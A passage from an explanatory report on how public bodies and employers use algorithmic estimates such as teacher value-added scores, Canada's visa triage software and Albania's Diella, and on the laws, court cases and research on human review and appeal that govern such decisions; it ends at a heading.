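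Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 grades. Teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. That made the test too easy, because a teacher's ranking in 2020 could be wrong. Even so, the model often missed the exact grade.

Pupils lost university places and protested in the streets. On 17 August, four days after publishing the results, the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher. Scotland had abandoned a similar system a few days earlier. Ofqual's chair later told members of parliament that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept such a system. The government gave way without a court ruling, because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Employees who receive individual scores can rarely do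 that.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. For some of the simpler ones, the software also approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer still checks whether there is another reason to keep the person out, makes the final decision and can reopen the question of eligibility. Only officers can refuse a visa. They don't see the software's rules or analysis, though they might draw conclusions from the lack of an automatic approval.

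The software is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council suggested testing more complex methods, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these official accounts with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had assessed the system's impact, as a federal directive on automated decisions requires. The department rated the overall impact as moderate and the impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions on the assessment form ask for a longer explanation.

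Applicants on Reddit mostly discussed how much money to show, how long to wait and whether their nationality mattered. One said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour stopover in Canada, partly because his finances were "insufficient". The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stopover. Another user reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would count against them later.

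People rarely mentioned the software. The official documents let an auditor understand how the system works, but an applicant can't learn from them how much money is enough. So applicants share their experiences and guess, which helps those with common circumstances more than those with unusual ones.

The evidence from Reddit is limited. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 160 (5 per cent) dealt specifically with visitor visas. People with a problem are more likely to post than people whose visa arrived on time. Officers made all the refusals, and the study can't show that the software lengthened anyone's wait.

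The researchers' stronger point is that automatic approval speeds up routine applications, so it most benefits people who were likely to succeed anyway. Officers might spend the time they save on harder cases, which would help everyone, but the department's assessment sets out no steps to ensure this. A system that can only approve people can therefore still leave others worse off by moving them further back in the queue.

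### Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister who would run public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had been an assistant on the government's online portal since that January, helping people obtain official documents.

Legally, Diella was not a minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to stand for parliament, and only citizens are eligible. The constitution would have to change before software could hold the post, so whatever Diella produces needs a human official to give it legal force.

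Rama announced a plan to move decisions on tenders to Diella in stages, but cited no tender that Diella had already decided. His announcement is therefore evidence of what a government wanted to delegate, but not of how well such delegation works.

People still run the software. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest, while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging at the agency. The allegations were about officials' conduct and did not concern Diella's decisions.

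### Who had to prove the figure right or wrong

When nobody can establish the true figure, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Applicants for Canadian visas have always had to satisfy an officer that they will leave the country. The software spares some of them a full eligibility check, but the others still have to make their case without knowing what would be enough.

Australian law required the state to have evidence of a debt before claiming it. In practice, the agency shifted the burden to recipients by treating a missing payslip as confirmation of their averaged income. Recipients who had kept their records could clear themselves, because they had an actual income that the records could prove.

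English pupils had no such evidence, because the exam that would have provided it never took place. They could ask their school to appeal if the data were wrong, but they could not challenge their place in the ranking or argue that they would have done better than the model predicted. Ofqual could not prove that any individual grade was right either. An employee with a low impact estimate is in a similar position, because the outcome that would settle the question never happened.

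The Dutch conservation group had the easiest task. Authorities must be certain that a project will do no harm, so the group only had to raise reasonable doubts about the official estimate, not produce a better one. Uncertainty about an estimate counts against a Dutch farmer, who is asking for permission, but it protected Houston's teachers because the district wanted to take away something they already had.

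## What does the law demand before an estimate may bind?

Few laws, if any, mention impact estimates. Whether an agency may act on one depends on general rules about who holds the power to decide, whether a human has to take part, what the agency owes the person affected, and what it has to check before it uses the software. Most of these rules govern how an agency reaches a decision, and hardly any require the estimate to be accurate.

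### Who may decide

A body with a legal power to make a decision can't normally hand that decision to somebody else without legal authority. An English court applied this rule in 1970, after the housing minister refused to let a company, H Lavender & Son, dig gravel from farmland. The minister had the power to allow it, but he refused because his policy was to follow the agriculture minister's objections. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An appointing body that always picks whoever has the highest estimate runs a similar risk, even if it signs every appointment letter itself.

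Officials may still take advice and follow general policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), Britain's highest court let a department refuse grants for any item costing less than £25, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an agency could adopt a cut-off for impact estimates, but it would have to listen to a teacher who said her class was unusual.

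American agency heads can generally delegate decisions to their own staff, but they usually need permission from Congress to delegate them to outsiders, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). The humanities grants ruling relied partly on the lack of such permission. An agency that buys scores from a company would reply that the company only supplies information, which the law allows. Whether that is true depends on whether officials ever depart from the scores.

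The Constitution limits who can appoint senior federal officials. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court found that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, had chosen a judge whom only the commissioners could appoint. An investment adviser whom that judge had ruled against won a new hearing before someone else. So if software chose an official and nobody with the power to appoint really approved the choice, people affected by that official's decisions might have grounds to challenge them.

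An Australian court has considered whether software can make a decision. In 2014 a tax officer typed some details into a program that produced a standard letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which seemed to include the interest he owed. He paid, and the office then asked for more interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest. In the majority's view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and the officer had never decided to waive anything. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change because machines now do some or all of the deciding.

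Under the majority's test, an employee who receives an automatic dismissal letter might argue that nobody has dismissed her. But she might also have nothing to challenge, because some rights of review apply only to decisions. Parliament can avoid the problem by treating a program's output as an official's decision, as Australia's social security law does. Such a provision settles who is responsible, but it doesn't make the output lawful, and the welfare agency had one throughout the unlawful Robodebt scheme.

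Germany has one of the clearest limits. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between several lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether someone meets a vague standard, such as being suitable for a post.

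The German constitution requires the state to fill public posts by aptitude, qualifications and professional achievement, and the courts give public employers a margin in judging these. Because of that margin, Section 35a rules out a fully automatic appointment on merit. Special statutes can set a different rule for their field. For example, German tax offices can issue automated assessments unless a case gives them a reason to involve an official. Section 35a doesn't stop an official from using an estimate to prepare a decision. Italy's highest administrative court has been more open to automating discretionary decisions, though it still requires a human who can reject the result.

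### May a machine decide alone

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally may not make a decision about someone by automated processing alone if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly serious way. A dismissal or a refusal of a job would count. There are three exceptions:

- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
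- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An employer can rarely rely on consent, because an employee who fears for her job can't freely refuse. An agency that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The hardest word in Article 22 is "solely", because an organisation can usually name a human who approved the result. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave that person a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

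The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender could not have explained the score, and SCHUFA, as the supplier of only a preparatory figure, would not have had to explain it.

If a European school district used scores as Houston did, the scores could count as decisions even if an officer signed each letter. A court would have to extend the reasoning from a credit company to a public employer, but the gap in legal protection would be much the same. The outcome would be less clear if the score made up 30 per cent of an evaluation, because the Court of Justice did not say how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. In the case before it, the referring German court had found that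 a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The SCHUFA judgment also contains one of the few legal requirements on the quality of an estimate. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. The court, drawing on the regulation's preamble, said these include using appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and keeping the risk of error low. Nobody has yet tested whether a value-added model with Houston's error rates would meet this requirement.

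A Dutch case helps show what counts as real human involvement. Uber's systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

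Private companies can pay heavy fines for breaking the rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22. A public employer may face none, because the regulation lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and Germany generally doesn't.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present, Turki explains, the availability of an equally effective human alternative can be relevant to whether automation was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, that alternative would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position.

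The change would matter most for public employees on contracts. In many European countries, career officials are formally appointed instead, so their employer would probably still need a statute authorising the automated decision.

The Commission wanted to turn the right in the article into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, but member states have been less keen on the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a working draft from May, again set out the article as a right with exceptions.

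The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects Parliament to reach one in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

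France uses the second exception. Its law authorises officials to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, approved this in June 2018 because the law came with conditions. The authority must tell people that an algorithm was used, may not process sensitive data such as health or political opinions, and must allow an administrative appeal, which an algorithm can't decide alone. It also can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret.

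The Constitutional Council added that officials must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain in detail how it treated a particular person. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This doesn't ban every system that learns from data. A value-added model calculates new weights each year, and a ministry could check and approve them before using the scores. A fixed language model doesn't revise its own rules either, but the authority still couldn't explain the model's grades in enough detail. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the authority doesn't control its development.

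Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules since it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations, in most cases, to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and offer human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

### What the agency must tell the person

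People can't contest an estimate if they don't know how the agency reached it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what EU law requires in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit was too poor according to an automated assessment, and she asked how the assessment worked.

The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the company might tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

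Suppose a district dismisses teachers whose index is below −2. A teacher with an estimate of −3.0 points and a standard error of 1.3 has an index of about −2.3. To give her this kind of explanation, the district could tell her that she would have reached the cut-off with an estimate of −2.6, which means her pupils would have needed to gain about 0.4 points more on average. The explanation could describe the calculation accurately and show her how close she was, but it would not show whether the estimate was right, because the model's prediction for her pupils could have been too high.

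Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company wanting to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't replace that weighing with a rule that normally refuses access.

This right to an explanation depends on Article 22, so it applies when a decision is automated in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment. An official who treats a score as one modest factor owes the person less under this rule, although national law may separately require reasons.

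French law is more specific about what an authority has to disclose. If a person asks, the authority must explain how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations it carried out. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it doesn't state that an algorithm was used. A French employee who, like the American humanities grantees, did not know about ChatGPT's role could have a fully automated decision annulled for the missing notice alone.

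The Digital Omnibus could make it harder to obtain personal data in the EU. Turki reports that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Dismissed employees usually do want such evidence. The Council of the EU's May draft was narrower and would require the employer to demonstrate an abusive intention.

From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, and what personal information the programs use. Applicants could then learn from the policies that an estimate exists, but the amendment gives them no right to learn their own score or to have a person reconsider it.

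### How much process a dismissal requires in the United States

The US Constitution has no rule like Article 22. If the government wants to take away a protected interest, the question is how much procedure fairness requires, and courts usually answer it with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits until officials concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he could work. He argued that he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

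- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and how much other safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. The Court thought it was enough that he could answer in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later, partly because the decision rested on routine medical reports by specialists. It also held that the risk of error should be judged across cases in general, not from rare exceptions.

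A permanent public employee has a strong private interest in keeping the job. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that such an employee must receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before losing the job. An agency that gives the employee only a score arguably fails to explain its evidence.

The risk of error depends on the statistics. In the earlier illustration, a cut-off of −2 applied to a single year flagged 250 of a district's 500 weak teachers and 216 of its 9,500 average ones, so 46 per cent of those flagged were average.

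Different safeguards would catch different mistakes. Letting a teacher rerun the calculation would reveal a wrong test score or a fault in the code, like the one in Washington that led to 44 wrong evaluations. But it wouldn't help any of the 216 average teachers, who need more evidence because their scores are correctly calculated and they had bad luck.

Suppose the district acts only if a teacher falls below −2 in two separate years. An average teacher has about a 2.3 per cent chance of this each year, so the chance of two bad years is 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.05 per cent, which flags about 5 of the 9,500. A weak teacher has a 50 per cent chance each year and a 25 per cent chance of two bad years, which flags 125 of the 500. Only about 4 per cent of the people flagged are now average. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two years are independent, so the two-year rule doesn't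 protect a teacher whom the model underrates every year.

The government's interest weighs on the other side, because the district must wait a year and will miss 125 weak teachers whom the stricter rule would have caught. A judge who accepted Chetty's estimate that a year with a very weak teacher costs a class $1.4 million in lifetime earnings might consider the delay too expensive. An independent classroom observation would take less time and would probably be easier to justify under *Mathews*, if it added new information.

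A court could also use the *Mathews* test to decide how sure the government must be, as the Supreme Court did in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) when it required clear and convincing evidence before a state could end parents' rights to their children. Public employees have much less protection. One statute lets an agency dismiss federal staff for poor performance on only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept even if others would disagree. An impact estimate with a large standard error might be enough when an official who knows the employee's work supports it.

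Courts sometimes object that a figure is inaccurate, not only that it is secret. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of disabled people, and some people's budgets fell even though their needs had grown. In 2016 a federal judge held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The Houston ruling protected teachers' ability to check their scores, whereas the Idaho ruling also required the state to have a tool that worked. But the people in Idaho were entitled to a budget that met their needs, and there was good evidence of those needs. An error in an impact estimate is harder to prove.

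### What the agency must do before using the software

The EU, Canada and the US government also regulate what happens before anyone receives a decision. The EU's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to most of the federal government. The US Office of Management and Budget issued its current rules on high-impact AI in April 2025.

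| | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | US budget-office rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Suppliers and users of AI, public and private | Most federal departments | Federal agencies |
| When the main duties apply | AI meant for hiring, promotion, dismissal or evaluating performance, with some exceptions | Systems that make or support administrative decisions, with more duties at higher impact levels | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision |
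| Checks before use | Tests of accuracy, data and risks; public bodies must also assess effects on fundamental rights | A published impact assessment and tests for bias; expert review from level 2 | Testing and a written impact assessment |
| Role of humans | Competent people must be able to override the system | A person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4 | Trained staff must provide suitable oversight |
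| What the person affected gets | Notice and an explanation | Notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision | Human review and appeal where appropriate |

The EU rules cover more recruitment software than the American ones. Guidance in the European Commission's *Employment* treats software that scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview as high-risk. It also treats tools that rank candidates as high-risk, even when the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking, because the ranking is a main input to the decision. OPM's August memo, by contrast, exempts scoring if an official confirms each score.

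Dismissal has a broad meaning too. In one European Commission example, a tutoring website automatically closes a tutor's account after low ratings. The Commission counts this as termination, whatever the company calls it, because the tutor can no longer work there.

Another of the Commission's examples closely resembles Italy's assignment of teachers. A public administration uses AI to assign successful candidates to posts, based on test scores, preferred locations, vacancies and seniority. Appeals are possible, but the output is decisive in practice, so the Commission classes the system as high-risk. However, the Act covers only software that counts as AI, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Italy's 2015 program, a set of if/then rules, might therefore fall outside the Act.

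An impact estimate for an employee would be hard to fit within the Act's exceptions. Systems that do narrow tasks, such as scheduling interviews or confirming that an applicant holds a professional licence, can fall outside the high-risk rules. But these exceptions don't cover systems that profile people, and EU law defines profiling to include evaluating someone's performance at work. The main uncertainty is whether a conventional value-added model counts as AI. It learns its weights from data, which suggests that it does, but the Commission has said that some simple statistical methods do not.

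These high-risk duties were due to apply to employment systems by August 2026, but on 7 May the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them. *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, from the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* applies that date to the list of systems that includes employment. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the deal also sets fixed dates for the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved the changes in June. On that timetable, European employees have to rely on Article 22 and national law for another year.

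In Canada, whether a human must make the final decision depends on a score that departments give their own systems. A questionnaire produces an impact score between 0 and 100 per cent. Level 2 ends at 50 per cent, and level 3, where a human must make the final decision, starts just above it. If a department has adopted at least 80 per cent of the listed safeguards, the questionnaire reduces the score by 15 per cent. A system that scored 55 per cent would then drop to about 47 per cent, so adopting the safeguards, even if they are good ones, would allow the software to make the final decision.

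The directive originally applied to services for the public, but a 2023 revision extended it to decisions about the government's own staff. The department that assessed Canada's visa software rated its effect on rights as slight, which suggests a risk in letting an agency judge its own tools. Publishing the assessments helps, because outsiders can at least see the answers and object.

The American rules gave agencies until April 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place, get a waiver or stop using the AI. The rules are binding instructions to agencies from the president's budget office, so an employee generally can't sue to enforce them. They don't apply to states or cities, so Houston's school district could use the same software without any of these checks unless Texas law or a court required them.

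### Applicants, probationers and political appointees

Much of the American protection does not cover people who have no protected interest in a post. David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university decided not to rehire him and gave no reason. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because the contract promised him nothing after its end date. Wanting or needing a job does not create a protected interest. An applicant for a public post is normally in the same position, so the *Mathews* test does not apply.

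An employee without a protected interest can sometimes demand a hearing to clear their name, but only if the government publicly made a false and seriously damaging accusation, such as dishonesty, while dismissing them. Courts generally don't consider an accusation of poor work serious enough, so publishing someone's low impact estimate would probably not entitle them to a hearing, even if it made it hard for them to find another job.

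American federal agencies typically put new staff on probation for a year or two. Since President Trump changed the default in April 2025, probationers lose their jobs when the period ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them would benefit the public. The agency may consider, among other things, whether the person would advance its goals, which is close to asking about impact. An official could certify people based solely on an AI grade, and everyone else would lose their job.

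Rules about who holds the power to decide can still help such people. In February 2025, federal agencies dismissed thousands of probationary employees, many with standard letters citing poor performance. That September, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held that the Office of Personnel Management had unlawfully ordered the dismissals, because Congress had given each agency the power to hire and fire. He did not order the agencies to take everyone back, but he required them to tell the affected staff that performance was not the reason.

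Political appointees have even less legal protection. A president can usually dismiss them for any reason or none, so they have no legal complaint even if the estimate behind their dismissal is badly wrong. Trump also set out in January 2025 to move career staff who influence policy into a new category without the usual rights to appeal a dismissal. OPM estimated that the category might cover about 50,000 posts.

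Anti-discrimination laws still protect most applicants and probationers. A hiring score that wrongly excludes older people or women can lead to a successful lawsuit, but one that makes random mistakes about everybody probably won't.

European rules leave a smaller gap because they don't depend on a protected interest. Article 22 covers applicants rejected by software as well as employees dismissed by it, and the AI Act lists both recruitment and termination. Germany goes further for its career officials. Before appointing one, the authority must tell the unsuccessful candidates and normally wait about two weeks so that they can ask a court to stop the appointment. Courts leave the authority room for judgment in assessing candidates, so a candidate who argues only that her estimate should have been a few points higher will probably lose. She has a good chance if she shows that officials ignored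 part of her record.

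## Do human review and appeal catch a wrong estimate?

Wrong estimates can go uncorrected even when a person checks each result and anyone affected can appeal, the safeguards officials often cite to defend decisions based on estimates. In experiments, reviewers don't simply obey software, but they are often poor at telling which of its results are wrong. Appeals work best against mistakes in the records, and much less well against an estimate that misjudges the person even though its data and arithmetic are correct.

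### Experiments on reviewers

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands on a decision much like Houston's. Participants had to choose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that human experts had.

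In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from experts, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not clearly differ between advice from an algorithm and advice from experts.

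The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also showed no automation bias, but this time the effect of stereotypes did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. The earlier effect may have been a fluke, or civil servants may differ from the public in other ways.

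The results on automation bias are only partly reassuring. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in experts, so they would not have detected people trusting both too much. Participants also had no backlog of cases and no supervisor who might ask why they had disagreed. Those pressures probably explain much of the deference in Poland and Houston.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust.

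Reviewers who behave this way will correct some errors, but more for some groups than for others. Suppose a model wrongly gives low scores to 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If reviewers reject 40 of the majority teachers' scores but only 20 of the minority teachers' scores, 60 majority teachers and 80 minority teachers will lose their jobs by mistake, and the reviewers will have caused that difference.

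### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments have made human oversight a central safeguard without checking that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

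Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges err in the other direction, often overriding software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

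The usual remedies don't seem to help much. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In several studies, explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Software can also change what officials care about. In simulated cases, judges and students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. A principal who sees an impact estimate might likewise start to define good teaching as whatever raises test scores.

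How often a reviewer disagrees with the software is a poor measure of how well the reviewer catches its errors, though some regulators have suggested that a decision counts as automated if the human agrees too often. In the earlier illustration, a cut-off of −2 flagged 250 weak teachers and 216 average ones. Suppose one reviewer rejects 43 per cent of the flags at random. The district then dismisses 142 weak teachers and 123 average ones, so 46 per cent of those dismissed are average, the same share as among those flagged. A second reviewer also rejects 43 per cent of the flags, but knows enough to clear 70 per cent of the average teachers and only 20 per cent of the weak ones. The district then dismisses 200 weak teachers and 65 average ones, so about a quarter of those dismissed are average.

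Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad tool look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. The court required a written warning about the score's weaknesses and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough for that use.

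This is a little unfair to the court, which was describing only one sentence. But the contradiction does apply to an agency that defends an impact estimate in general by saying it never determines the result.

The best reply to Green is that reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. Someone who has only the same facts as the algorithm will find it hard to evaluate a prediction. A principal has watched the teacher work and may know that three of her pupils were ill during the test. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also had information that was missing from their tool, which predicted whether a child would be removed from home. An evaluation found that they overrode many of its erroneous scores. Green himself mentions this evaluation, alongside other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

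So review can help, but the reply supports only review by people who have their own evidence and time to consider it. An officer who receives a score and a form to sign has neither. The reply also doesn't fully answer Green's second argument, since good reviewers can make it easier to defend a tool that an agency should never have bought. That problem is hard to avoid, though, because the advance approval Green wants from elected bodies or the public would also lend legitimacy to a bad tool.

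An easy improvement is to make reviewers write down a preliminary decision before they see the estimate. Green cites experiments in which this helped people use algorithmic advice. It would also keep the reviewer's opinion independent of the estimate. Houston's teachers alleged that classroom ratings were adjusted to match the score, and a rating adjusted that way can't serve as a check on the score.

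### Advice from a language model

A language model gives the official a written argument along with its rating, and a fluent argument may be harder to reject than a number. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested language models' judgements by asking them which of two homeless people should have priority for help. The researchers combined the answers into full rankings, which reproduced neither an official points system nor caseworkers' real decisions. The models' judgements could also change with the choice of model, the wording of the question or randomness in how a model generates text.

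Newer models may be more consistent. A reviewer can check this by asking for the same assessment several times before reading any of the arguments, though a consistent rating can still be wrong.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) looks at child welfare caseworkers, who usually discuss unclear cases with colleagues and supervisors. It found that language models can't replace those discussions on their own. It also warns that restrictive contracts with suppliers can make it hard for staff to find out about the model, and that staff may come to rely on it too much. Neither study measured whether officials decide better or worse after reading a model's advice, which an agency would need to know before counting on its staff to catch the model's mistakes.

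### Who can say that they didn't decide

When a wrong estimate ends someone's career, at least four parties can each truthfully say that they did not make the decision:

- The software company supplied a number. It did not choose the cut-off or dismiss anyone.
- The agency's managers chose the software and the cut-off, but left every case to an official who was free to disagree.
- The reviewing official signed the letter, but did not choose the software, could not inspect it and had no time to investigate.
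- The minister or mayor set a target for removing weak staff and never saw a name.

In practice the blame tends to fall on the official, who had the least control over the system. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the officers' investigation, as did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The officers had made a serious mistake, but they had not decided to use such a system.

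Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that sorted jobseekers, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion".

Courts can refuse to let an agency blame its algorithm. France's rights ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, states in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) that an agency can't point to the algorithm when someone disputes a decision. The American judge in the humanities grants case took the same view of ChatGPT. This makes the agency liable, but it doesn't identify who inside the agency should have acted differently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) treats the ability to name the responsible official or institution as a precondition for accountability. An agency could publish in advance who approved the cut-off, who is responsible for the data and who can suspend the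 system.

It should also keep a record of how often officials depart from the estimate. *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron's much-cited article on automated government decisions, describes an American case in which an agency had followed its policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A federal appeals court held that the agency had in fact adopted a rule. American agencies normally have to publish a new rule in draft and answer the public's comments before they apply it. Employees could use such a record to argue that an "advisory" estimate had become a binding rule that nobody had the chance to comment on.

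### Three things a person can contest

An appeal against an estimate can mean three different things, and the person appealing needs different evidence for each.

Errors in the data are the easiest to contest. A teacher can say that the district credited her with a pupil who had moved away in October, or recorded a test score of 61 as 16. She knows whom she taught, and the district holds the class lists and results. A clerk can settle the matter in an afternoon if the district is willing to correct her score afterwards, which Houston was not.

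To contest the calculation, a person has to show that the software did not process the data as intended. She needs the code, everybody's data and a log of the steps, and usually an expert to read them. The supplier often holds the code and treats it as a trade secret. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that American courts have refused even criminal defendants access to the code behind the evidence against them. It proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers, since a company's staff may be the only people who know that its software is faulty.

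Citron found that automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, or record of the facts and rules behind each step. Colorado's system had also imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. If a patient lost her cover, the state had no record to show her which rule had caused it.

Third, she can accept the data and the arithmetic but argue that the result is still poor evidence of how well she does her job. She may have had an unlucky year, or the model may underrate everyone who takes difficult classes. Evidence for either explanation comes from studies of thousands of teachers over many years. The agency has the records for such a study but may never have commissioned one, and a teacher can't reproduce it from her own file. She can offer other evidence about herself, such as earlier scores and classroom observations, but an appeal panel that is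 allowed to check only the calculation can't consider it.

The choice of measure can matter more than any error. The French education ministry's standard tool ranks university applicants on their grades alone. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective university, uses a formula that looks at how far each applicant's grades are above the class average, and also favours applicants with grants and those from a programme for disadvantaged schools. According to the Defender of Rights, 12 per cent of the applicants the university considered eligible in 2023 had grants, compared with 5 per cent under the ministry's tool, and 19 per cent came from the schools programme, compared with 3 per cent. A student rejected under either formula could check every figure and find nothing wrong. Her complaint would be about which students the university wants, and a person reviewing one file can't change that.

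### How often people appeal, and how often they win

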